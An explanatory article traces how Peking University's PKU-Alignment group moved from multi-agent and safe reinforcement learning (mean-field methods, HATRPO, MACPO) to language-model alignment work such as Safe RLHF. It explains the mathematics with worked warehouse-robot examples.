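# How Peking University's alignment group grew out of multi-agent and safe reinforcement learning

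## The group and the ideas behind its work

PKU-Alignment is a research group at Peking University that works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. It belongs to PAIR Lab (the PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab), which Yaodong Yang leads at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The group's two best-known works date from 2023. BeaverTails is a dataset of human judgements about the safety and helpfulness of chatbot answers, and Safe RLHF is an algorithm that trains a language model to be helpful while limiting harm. The university's promotional page, *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, adds Aligner, a later alignment method, and RICE, a set of four aims for alignment (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality). The page also lists the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard among the team's achievements,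 but the group's own paper, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024), credits that standard to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

The group's older interests are still visible on its GitHub page. PKU-Alignment describes itself there as a team working on alignment techniques for large language models, but three of the four projects at the top of the page are tools for safe reinforcement learning, which trains robots and other agents to stay within safety limits. Yang's listed fields also seem to have shifted. His undated faculty page, Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*, lists reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and game theory, but not alignment. A December 2023 profile, SCAI's *Yaodong Yang* (2023), lists alignment alongside reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems. The faculty page is probably older, since it credits him with more than 70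 papers and the profile with more than 100. This shift is consistent with the group having come to alignment from other fields, though a list of fields on a staff page is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking. PAIR Lab's *Our Mission* now lists safe and multi-agent reinforcement learning, game theory and the training of language models on human feedback together.

### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

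Reinforcement learning trains a learner, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A robot that carries boxes across a warehouse, for example, might receive one point for each box it delivers. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

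The standard mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot stands, how fast it is moving), a set of actions (its motor commands) and a reward function. It also has a probability for each state in which the robot might start, and a probability for each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that how the robot reached its present state makes no difference to what happens next. A policy π gives each action a in each state s a probability, π(a|s). The measure of how good a policy is, J(π), is the reward it collects on average:

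J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over many runs, and r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a box delivered ten steps from now is worth about a third of a box delivered now.

### Trust regions and PPO

In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters a little at a time. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates the advantage of every action the agent took, meaning how much better that action was than the policy's average from the same state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

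But these estimates come from the old policy. Once the robot drives differently, it enters aisles that the data barely cover, where the estimates are unreliable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) note in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking several steps on the same data often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

A trust region is a bound on how far one training step may move the policy. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method from 2015, measures the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. At each step, TRPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated advantage among those whose average divergence from the old policy is at most δ. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved an upper bound on how much a single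 step can lower J(π), which shrinks with the square root of δ. This explains why small steps are safer. But the bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so it is too loose to be a good guide to how small the steps need to be.

TRPO is also awkward to program. Schulman and colleagues replaced it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which drops the explicit bound and changes the objective. For each recorded action, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. With A for the advantage, it then maximises the average of

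min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the robot turned left with probability 0.10 and the turn worked out well. The objective rises as the new probability climbs to 0.12 and is flat after that, so this one piece of evidence gives no reason to go further. For a turn that worked out badly, the objective goes flat once the probability falls to 0.08. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If an earlier step made the bad turn more likely, the unclipped term is the smaller one and the whole penalty counts.

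Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, though a single task made it negative. They also tested a penalty for KL divergence, whose weight doubled when the divergence after an update was well above a target and halved when it was well below. The best average for that version was 0.74.

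PPO is only roughly a trust region method, since clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside its interval but does not prevent it. PPO has lasted despite this. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative for training chatbots, and it defines PPO with the same formula that Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated robots.

### Costs, cost limits and the Lagrange multiplier

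J(π) has no separate term for harm, so if the warehouse robot hits the shelves, it loses points only if its designer included a penalty, and the designer has to guess how large to make it. Achiam and colleagues argue that stating the reward and the safety requirements separately is more convenient for many applications. Their example is a factory arm learning to assemble a new product, which could damage itself or the plant, or hurt nearby workers, while it experiments.

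The constrained Markov decision process, which they take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, does this by adding a second number at each step. This is the cost, a number for harm or danger that the system records separately from the reward. J_c(π) is the average discounted total of the costs, worked out just as J(π) is for rewards, and b is the cost limit. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

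Each kind of harm can have its own cost and limit. If two policies both stay within the limits, the one with more reward ranks higher, even if it is more dangerous.

One common way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is never negative:

J(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − b)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which is raised if the policy's cost is over the limit and lowered if it is under. The adjustable KL penalty in the PPO experiments worked in much the same way, but it was adjusted according to the size of the policy change instead of the cost.

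Suppose the warehouse robot has two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, the slow one earns 6 at a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 2. Driving fast all the time breaks the limit, and driving slowly all the time leaves part of it unused. The robot can do better by picking a policy at random before each run. If it picks the fast policy with probability p, its average cost is 1 + 3p, which reaches 2 when p is one third. Its average reward is then 6 + 4p, or about 7.33.

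The matching value of λ is 4/3. Leaving out the λ × b term, which is the same for both policies, the fast one then scores 10 − (4/3 × 4) and the slow one 6 − (4/3 × 1), both about 4.67. With λ at 1, the fast policy would score higher, 6 to 5, but its cost would break the limit and λ would rise. With λ at 2, the slow policy would score higher, 4 to 2, and λ would fall. If each update changes λ by a tenth of the gap between cost and limit, a fast run adds 0.2 and a slow run subtracts 0.1. So λ holds steady only with two slow runs for every fast one, which is the one-in-three mixture described earlier. λ also measures how much reward the robot gains when the limit is raised. Raising it from 2 to 3 would let the robot drive fast two times in three and increase its average reward to about 8.67, which is 4/3 more than before.

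The average cost of this mixture is exactly 2, although no single run has a cost of 2. One run in three has a cost of 4, twice the limit, and the constraint allows this because it applies to the average. That may be sensible if the cost measures wear on a motor, but much less so if a cost of 4 means that the robot has hit someone. In that case, a designer would want a lower limit or a different kind of constraint.

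Another weakness of the multiplier is that λ reacts to costs after they have occurred. Achiam and colleagues pointed out that existing methods of this type could arrive at a policy within the limits but did not guarantee that every policy during training would be within them. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), requires each new policy to stay inside the trust region and to have an estimated cost within the limit. The estimate can be wrong, so a step may still exceed the limit, but they bound the excess in the same way as the loss of reward. Yang and his colleagues later used both approaches, CPO's for teams of robots and the multiplier for language models.

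### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A warehouse robot's reward can come from a counter, but a counter can't measure the quality of a chatbot's answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people. For Dai and colleagues, conventional RLHF is the three-step method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

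The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate answers written by people. In the second step, people choose the answer they prefer from two or more that the model gave to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The third step is reinforcement learning, usually with PPO. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the policy is the language model's distribution over answers to a prompt. Training shifts that distribution towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

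The second step needs a way to get from comparisons to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer y₁ to prompt x the score R(y₁, x), and answer y₂ the score R(y₂, x), then the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(y₁, x) − R(y₂, x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. With a lead of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a probability of about 73 per cent, and with a lead of 3, about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. With a lead of 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other.

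The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. This hardly matters for ordinary RLHF, which just aims to raise the score, but it matters a great deal for limiting harm. A cost limit requires a score at which harm begins, and comparisons alone can't set one, though they can teach a network that one answer is more harmful than another. Dai and colleagues had to deal with this before they could treat a chatbot's safety as a constraint.

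### The main works in order

The table lists the most important works in the group's history, starting from Yang's time in London. Where the date column names a conference, the year is when the work was published there. In the most recent work, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) return to game theory, with a negotiation framework for reconciling the values of different cultures in language models.

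| Date | Work | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning | A way to train very large numbers of agents together |
| 2021 | Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) | CPO for teams of agents |
| 2023 | OmniSafe | Software for research on safe reinforcement learning |
| 2023 (NeurIPS) | Safety-Gymnasium | Benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning |
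| 2023 | BeaverTails | Dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers |
| October 2023 | Safe RLHF | RLHF with a cost limit; at the ICLR conference in 2024 |
| 2025 (NeurIPS) | SafeVLA | Safety constraints for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions |
| 2025 (NeurIPS) | Safe RLHF-V | Safety training for models that handle images as well as text |
| 2026 (ACL) | Nash Consensus Negotiation | Game theory applied to cultural values in language models |

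## Multi-agent reinforcement learning from London to Beijing, 2018 to 2022

Yaodong Yang's early research was on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in one environment and affect each other's results. He did much of it in London, and some of his collaborators there were still his co-authors when he moved to Beijing.

### From University College London to Peking University

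Yang took his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, his master's at Imperial College London and his doctorate at University College London (UCL), according to his faculty page. The Berggruen Institute's profile adds three jobs: senior manager at the insurer American International Group, principal researcher at Huawei UK and assistant professor at King's College London. Neither profile dates these posts, so the affiliations on his papers are a better guide to the timing. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) lists him at UCL. The first version of *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), from October 2021, lists him at King's, and a paper from February 2022 lists him at Peking University.

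Yang therefore probably moved in the winter of 2021–22, though affiliations on papers can change before or after the job does. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) first appeared in August 2021 and gives Yang a Peking address, but that address seems to come from a later revision.

Another Yaodong Yang also publishes on multi-agent learning and also worked for Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, so his work is easy to misattribute to the Peking researcher. This other Yang, who blogs as dong, took his master's at Tianjin University, worked for the lab in Hong Kong in 2020 and 2021, and began a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2022. In 2020 he published Qatten and Q-value Path Decomposition, two methods for training cooperative teams. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the two men separately. Its entry for the Peking researcher,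 *Yaodong Yang 0001*, gives UCL, Huawei in the UK and King's as his earlier affiliations.

### Learning among other learners

Suppose two robots have to cross a warehouse, and each can take a short aisle or a long one. A robot earns 10 if it takes the short aisle alone, 0 if both robots take it, and 6 whenever it takes the long aisle. If the second robot takes the short aisle one time in five, that aisle is worth 8 on average to the first robot, which learns to prefer it. But the second robot is learning too. Once it takes the short aisle three times in five, that aisle is worth only 4 on average to the first robot, so the first robot's preference is out of date.

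The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. A Markov decision process has fixed probabilities of rewards and next states, but here they change whenever another agent updates its policy. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual convergence proofs then no longer apply. A trust region is not enough to fix this, because an agent's estimates can become outdated even if its own policy stays the same.

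When agents learn as a team, it is also hard to work out whose action changed the reward. The reward may go up because of an agent's own action or because a teammate happened to try something good. Many methods deal with this by letting the agents share information during training, although each acts alone afterwards. However, estimates of how an agent should change its policy are noisier when they use the whole team's actions than when they use only the agent's own. Kuba and colleagues proved that this extra noise can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

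Game theory models such problems as stochastic games, also called Markov games. A stochastic game is a Markov decision process in which every agent chooses an action, and the rewards and the next state depend on all the actions together. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The warehouse is at a Nash equilibrium when one robot always takes the short aisle and the other always takes the long one. If only the first robot switched aisles, its reward would fall from 10 to 6, and if only the second switched, its reward would fall from 6 to 0. Nash Q-learning, a method from 2003, computes an equilibrium at every step of training, which is practical only for a handful of agents.

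### Replacing the neighbours with their average

The 2018 paper described an attempt to train hundreds of agents at once. It used the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. When other agents affect that reward, Q must also depend on their actions. If an agent has 20 neighbours with five possible moves each, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations of their moves.

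Yang and colleagues cut this down in two steps. They first assume that the Q-value of agent j is an average over its neighbours, taken one at a time:

Qʲ(s, all actions) = average over neighbours k of Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ)

They then replace each neighbour's action aᵏ with the mean action āʲ, which is the share of neighbours that chose each move:

Qʲ(s, all actions) ≈ Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ)

The 95 trillion combinations become five fractions, for example 40 per cent turning left and 30 per cent going ahead. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which extends the method, describes this as turning a many-agent problem into a two-agent problem. The name "mean field" comes from physics, where physicists similarly replace the pull of many particles with their average pull.

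The second step uses a Taylor expansion. Each neighbour's action is the mean action plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero, so the first-order error disappears, leaving a second-order error. Yang and colleagues bound this error for Q-functions that change smoothly, and argue that the errors tend to cancel when the neighbours are alike. When the neighbours differ, the mean action can hide important information, such as which one is driving towards a robot and which one is parked.

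Each agent's choice depends on the mean action, which itself depends on every agent's choice. The method resolves this circularity by starting from the previous mean action. Each agent then picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a, ā)), where a larger β favours the best actions more strongly. (The 2018 paper prints a minus sign before β, which would favour the worst actions.) *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) notes that relying on past actions can make agents slow to react to each other.

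A toy example in the 2018 paper has nine agents on a grid, each choosing up or down. An agent earns between −2 and 2 depending on how many of its four neighbours chose the same direction. Suppose an agent's estimate for matching all four is 0.82, and it then matches them and earns 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 2, to about 0.94. Repeated updates bring it to 2.

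Yang and colleagues proved that the Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, but under strong conditions. Agents must try every action in every state infinitely often and gradually stop exploring. The game at every stage of training must also have an equilibrium that is either the best possible outcome for everyone or a saddle point. They concede that this last condition is demanding, but report that learning seemed to converge in practice without it.

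#### The 2018 experiments

The first test, the Gaussian squeeze, is a model of traffic control. Each of N agents sends between 0 and 9 vehicles onto a main road, and the score is highest when the total x is a little over 400:

score = x × exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²)

With 100 agents, all the methods did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, the two mean-field methods still learned a good allocation, but the four rival methods failed to learn. The 100-agent version is an easy test because agents choosing at random would send about 450 vehicles in total, which scores very close to the maximum score of 423. The larger versions are much harder. A thousand agents choosing at random would send about 4,500 vehicles and score practically zero.

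The second test was the Ising model, a model of magnetism in which each point on a grid has a "spin" that points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Yang and colleagues made each spin on a 20 × 20 grid an agent, with a reward for alignment. Without access to the energy formula that physicists use to solve the model, the agents still reproduced the results of a standard simulation, including the temperature, about 1.2, at which order breaks down.

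Both tests suit the method unusually well, because averaging the other agents' actions loses little or nothing that affects the reward. In the Ising model, a spin's reward depends on its neighbours only through their sum, and in the Gaussian squeeze, the score depends only on the total. Success on these tests shows that the agents can learn from averages, but it is weaker evidence of how well averages work when the reward depends on which neighbour took which action.

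The third test, a battle between two armies of 64 agents on a grid, is more demanding in this respect. An agent earned 5 for a kill and 0.2 for attacking an enemy, and lost small amounts for moving, attacking an empty square or being attacked. After 2,000 rounds of training, each algorithm fought the others for another 2,000. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning. The mean-field version of another method, actor-critic, also beat its ordinary counterpart, but lost badly to independent Q-learning. So in this game the learning algorithm could matter more than whether agents took account of their neighbours' average behaviour. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256.

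Later researchers loosened some of the method's assumptions. The 2020 survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes a version for agents that have to estimate the mean action because they can't observe it exactly. But in 2021, Gu and colleagues, including Yang, listed the mean-field approach among methods whose special structure made it unclear how to add safety constraints.

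### Trust regions for a team

The mean-field method suits large crowds of similar agents, but some teams consist of a few agents with different jobs, such as the legs of a walking robot. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), Yang and his co-authors asked how such a team could learn with the steady improvement that trust regions offer a single agent. They considered only cooperative games, in which all the agents share one reward. Jun Wang of UCL, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, also co-wrote this one. Its first author, Jakub Grudzien Kuba, was affiliated with Huawei's UK research centre.

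One existing approach, MAPPO, applies PPO to a team and usually gives all the agents the same policy network. Kuba and colleagues show that this sharing can perform very badly, using a game with an even number of agents, n, each of which chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. Agents with the same policy do best by choosing at random with equal odds, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or one time in eight for four agents and about one in 500 for ten. A shared network can avoid this problem if it receives each agent's number as an input, so the example is a worst case.

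Separate policies bring a different problem, which Kuba and colleagues illustrate with two agents that each draw a number from a bell curve with a variance of 1. The reward is the product of the two numbers, and learning moves the centre of each curve. The centres start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. The trust region lets each centre move by up to 1.

The first agent sees that its partner's number is usually positive, so it moves its own centre up to 0.75, which would bring the average reward to about 0.19 if the partner stayed put. The partner sees a negative number, so it moves its centre down to −0.75, which would also give about 0.19 if the first agent stayed put. Because both move at once, the average reward is 0.75 × −0.75, or about −0.56. This is worse than before, even though both agents stayed within their trust regions.

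When the agents take turns, the first moves to 0.75 as before. The second takes into account that its partner's number is now usually positive and moves up to 1.25. The average reward rises to about 0.94.

### The advantage decomposition lemma

Turning this into a general method requires a measure of what each agent contributes. Kuba and colleagues define the value of a partial set of choices as the average total reward that follows when some agents' actions are fixed and the others act according to their current policies. The advantage of the next agent's action is the change in this value when that action is fixed too.

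Suppose two robots are about to lift a table, and the value of the state, averaged over everything they might do, is 2. The first robot grips its end firmly, which raises the value to 3. The second then lifts in time with the first, which raises it to 7. The first robot's advantage is 1 and the second's is 4, and their sum, 5, is the joint advantage of the two actions (7 − 2).

The advantage decomposition lemma states that this always works. For agents 1 to n in any order,

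A(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ)

where each term on the right is the advantage of one agent's action given the actions of the agents before it. The proof takes only a line, because each term is a difference between two successive values and everything in the middle cancels. No special assumption about the reward is necessary, whereas several earlier methods worked only if the team's Q-function could be split into separate functions for each agent.

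The order affects how much credit each agent gets. If the second robot chose first and its action alone raised the value from 2 to 4, its advantage would be 2 and the first robot's would be 3, but the total would still be 5. In the original order, the second robot's gain of 4 depends on what the first has done. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2023), which builds on the lemma, therefore goes too far in describing it as a tool that lets agents learn independently while improving the team's performance. The lemma had already appeared in the August 2021 paper on variance, where Kuba and colleagues used it to work out how much noise each agent adds.

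### One update after another

The new method turns the lemma into a training procedure. At each round it puts the agents in a random order. The first agent looks for a policy that improves its average advantage, with a penalty for moving far from its old policy. The second does the same, but measures its advantage on the assumption that the first is already using its new policy. This continues to the end of the line. Kuba and colleagues proved that the new joint policy satisfies

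J(new) ≥ J(old) + sum over agents of (L − C × D)

For each agent, L is the average advantage of its new policy given the new policies of the agents before it. D is the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies across all states. C is a constant that compensates for L still relying on the states that the old policies visited.

An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its old policy, because L and D are then both zero. Its best choice therefore gives a term of zero or more, whatever the earlier agents did. The sum of the terms can't be negative, so J can't fall. If the agents all updated at once, each would calculate L against its partners' old policies, and the terms could be negative once those partners had updated, as in the product game.

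Kuba and colleagues also proved that if every order of agents has some chance of being chosen, the joint policies the procedure converges towards are Nash equilibria. In a cooperative game, this means that no agent can improve the team's reward by changing its policy alone. The team may still be missing a better solution. For example, if one robot can't lift the table alone, both robots doing nothing is a Nash equilibrium.

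#### HATRPO and HAPPO

The exact procedure is impractical because C contains the same factor, 1/(1 − γ)², that makes the single-agent bound so loose, and with a penalty that large the agents' policies would barely change. Kuba and colleagues therefore offer two approximations. Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit on each agent's average KL divergence, as TRPO does. Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO) uses PPO's clipping. The proof of steady improvement applies to the exact procedure with exact advantages, and does not fully apply to either approximation.

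Both algorithms need to know how good an agent's actions are under its partners' new policies, although the data come from the old ones. They correct for this by reweighting. If A is the estimated joint advantage of a recorded set of actions, the agent uses

M = A × (new probability of the earlier agents' actions ÷ old probability)

If the first robot's update raises the probability of a firm grip from 0.50 to 0.60, a joint advantage of 5 counts as 6 when the second robot updates, because the first robot will now grip firmly more often. HAPPO replaces the advantage in PPO's clipped objective with this adjusted advantage, M.

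This way the team needs only one estimate of the joint advantage, not one for each agent. But the corrections multiply from one agent to the next. If ten agents have each made their recorded action 1.2 times as likely, the eleventh gives that sample more than six times its usual weight. In large teams, a few samples could therefore dominate an update.

### What the experiments showed

Kuba and colleagues first tested the algorithms on three difficult maps from a set of StarCraft II combat tasks, where a team of units has to defeat an enemy team. HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all won 100 per cent of their games, and the researchers concluded that the maps were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. Yet they write in the abstract that the new methods significantly outperformed strong rivals "on all tested tasks", which can't be true of these three.

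The better evidence comes from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which each body part, such as one leg of a spider, is a separate agent. HATRPO and HAPPO earned more reward than MAPPO, IPPO and MADDPG, and their results varied less between runs. HATRPO's lead over the other methods widened as the number of agents grew. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost every task, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to its stricter limit on policy changes.

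It is less clear how much of this came from updating the agents one after another. MAPPO and IPPO used one shared policy in the main comparison, so HATRPO and HAPPO differed from them in having separate policies as well as in the order of updates. MADDPG has separate policies, but it is an older method that differs in other ways.

The work continued in Beijing, where *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used HATRPO on tasks for a pair of robot hands. According to the documentation for the later software, PKU-MARL's *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, HAPPO consistently beat MAPPO on those tasks and in a football simulation, where its lead grew as the agents became more numerous and more varied. On two sets of StarCraft tasks, where most of the agents are alike, HATRPO and HAPPO were comparable to MAPPO or better, according to the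 same documentation. These results fit the idea that the method helps most when agents have different jobs.

The software is also an early sign of continuity between the multi-agent work and the alignment work. Jiaming Ji co-wrote the accompanying 2024 journal paper and, according to dblp, is also first author of the survey *AI Alignment*, with Yang as a co-author.

Kuba and colleagues ended their 2021 paper with a plan to add safety constraints to HATRPO and HAPPO, and MACPO followed within weeks. The next year, Yang's new university, Peking University, described its multi-agent research in *Multi-Agent* (2022), a page dated 19 December that names him as the person responsible for the theme. The page lists game-playing agents, robot swarms, computational economics and supply chains, but not AI safety or alignment. The closest item is reinforcement learning "based on risk measurement", which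 the page does not connect with harm to people. The list is only a rough guide to Yang's interests, since it also leaves out safe reinforcement learning, on which he had been publishing for more than a year.

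## Adding safety constraints to robot learning, 2021 to 2022

A team of agents can be unsafe even when each agent would be safe alone. Shangding Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that reach an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Either could cross safely alone, but they may crash if both go. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), which appeared in October 2021, addresses this problem by combining HATRPO's turn-by-turn updates with CPO's cost limits. Gu, the first author, was at the Technical University of Munich, and five of his co-authors, including Kuba, Jun Wang and Yaodong Yang, had also worked on HATRPO.

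Meanwhile, Juntao Dai and Jiaming Ji were working on cost limits for single agents at Zhejiang University. They later became lead authors of Safe RLHF, so the group's work on constraints has a second source besides Yang's research.

### Constrained Markov games

A constrained Markov game is a constrained Markov decision process with several agents. At each step, every agent i chooses an action aⁱ in the state s, and the team receives a single reward that depends on all the actions. Each agent also pays its own cost, Cⁱ(s, aⁱ), and has its own cost limit, bⁱ. The problem is to

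maximise J(π) subject to Jⁱ(π) ≤ bⁱ for every agent i

Here π is the joint policy, J(π) is the team's average discounted reward and Jⁱ(π) is agent i's average discounted cost. An agent can have several costs, each with its own limit.

With separate limits, one robot can't make up for another's dangerous driving by being extra careful. Each robot's cost at a given step depends only on the state and its own action, but its teammates can still affect its later costs because their actions help determine the next state. Gu and colleagues mention a car that runs a red light without endangering anyone immediately, but disrupts traffic and creates a hazard later. In a warehouse, a robot might leave a box in an aisle at no cost to itself and force the next robot to squeeze past the shelves.

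Few methods for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning existed in 2021. CMIX changed the team's reward to account for violated constraints, but did not guarantee safety during training. Safe Dec-PG required neighbouring agents to agree on shared parameters, which can rule out good solutions when agents have different jobs.

### The exact procedure and its guarantee

In its exact form, the new method starts each round with a joint policy that is within every limit. It calculates the reward advantages of the team's actions and the cost advantages of each agent's own actions. (A positive cost advantage means that an action leads to more cost than the policy's average from that state.) It then puts the agents in a random order, and each in turn looks for the policy that maximises

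L − C × D

L, C and D are as in the procedure behind HATRPO: the estimated gain in reward, a large constant, and the agent's largest KL divergence in any state. The agent's choice also has to satisfy

old cost + estimated change + K × (D + the earlier agents' divergences) ≤ cost limit

where K is another large constant, which allows for errors in the estimate. Finally, the agent has a trust region that becomes smaller when any of its teammates is close to a limit.

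Suppose two robots each have a cost limit of 2, K is 10, and their current costs are 1.5 and 1.8. The second robot is only 0.2 below its limit, so the first may change its policy by a divergence of at most 0.02. It makes a change of 0.01, with an estimated rise of 0.2 in its own cost. This reduces the second robot's margin by 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, leaving 0.1. The second robot must then find a policy for which the estimated rise in its own cost, plus ten times the divergence, is at most 0.1. A change of 0.005 with an estimated rise of 0.05 would exactly meet that limit.

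Under the theorem, the team's reward never falls from one round to the next, and every agent stays within its limits in every round. This holds if the first joint policy is within the limits, the advantages are exact for every state and action, and each agent solves its problem exactly. The limits apply to average discounted costs. With γ at 0.99, the value used in the experiments, a collision 500 steps into a run counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

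The proof about reward works as it does for HATRPO, but the proof about safety has a gap, at least in the February 2022 version. It bounds the rise in an agent's cost using the cost advantages of that agent's own actions, which can miss the effect of its teammates' new policies. Suppose the second robot alone decides whether an aisle is blocked, and a blocked aisle adds 1 to the first robot's cost. The first robot's actions don't affect its cost, so its cost advantages are all zero. The estimated change and K are then zero too, so the bound implies that the first robot's cost can't rise. But if the second robot goes from blocking the aisle in 50 per cent of runs to blocking it in 60 per cent, the first robot's average cost rises by about 0.1.

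This is the same kind of indirect effect as in the red-light example. Using cost advantages for the whole team's actions could close the gap, but each agent would then have to consider its effect on every teammate's costs as well as its own.

### MACPO with neural networks

The exact procedure is too cautious to be useful, as it was for HATRPO. With γ at 0.99, K is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage, so almost any change of policy would use up the margin. Checking the divergence in every state is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. MACPO, the practical algorithm, therefore gives each agent a simpler problem:

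maximise the estimated reward gain, subject to current cost + estimated change ≤ cost limit, and average KL divergence ≤ δ

The agents first run their current policies to collect data. For each agent in turn, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the network's parameters would affect the reward and the cost. It treats both effects as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic, so it can solve directly for a proposed step. If that step fails to improve the estimated reward or pushes the estimated cost over the limit, the algorithm shortens it and tries again.

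Sometimes no permitted step exists. For example, if a robot's cost is 3, its limit is 2, and the trust region allows a reduction of only 0.4, one update can't bring the cost within the limit. MACPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows. Gu and colleagues give the formula for this step for agents with a single cost.

The approximations especially weaken the protection between teammates. In the experiments, δ was a fixed number, 0.0065 for most of the simulated robots, so it did not shrink when a teammate came close to its limit. Agents also no longer set aside part of their margin for the others' changes. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that sampling errors, local approximations and limited searches prevent practical updates from guaranteeing that every run meets the constraints.

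Limiting average safety violations, even perfectly, would not be enough for some robots. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), Zhang, So and colleagues define safety as zero violations and report that methods built for average limits train unstably under that definition. MACPO is also slow, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose first author is Gu, notes that it needs a lot of computation.

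### The simpler alternative, MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method alongside MACPO. In MAPPO-Lagrangian the agents still take turns, but each one uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and PPO's clipped objective. The agent replaces its reward advantage with

reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

An action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2 scores 1 when λ is 1, so training makes it more likely. Raising λ to 2 lowers the score to −1, and training then makes the action less likely.

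MAPPO-Lagrangian needs only first derivatives, whereas MACPO also needs second derivatives of the KL divergence, which form a matrix that grows with the square of the number of parameters. But MAPPO-Lagrangian controls costs less tightly. MACPO checks each step against the cost limit before taking it, while MAPPO-Lagrangian takes five gradient steps per update and relies on λ to correct the result. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five steps may be too few early in training. In their pseudocode, λ restarts from zero each time an agent updates, though their list of settings includes a coefficient of 0.78, which may be the starting value in the software.

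### Experiments on simulated robots

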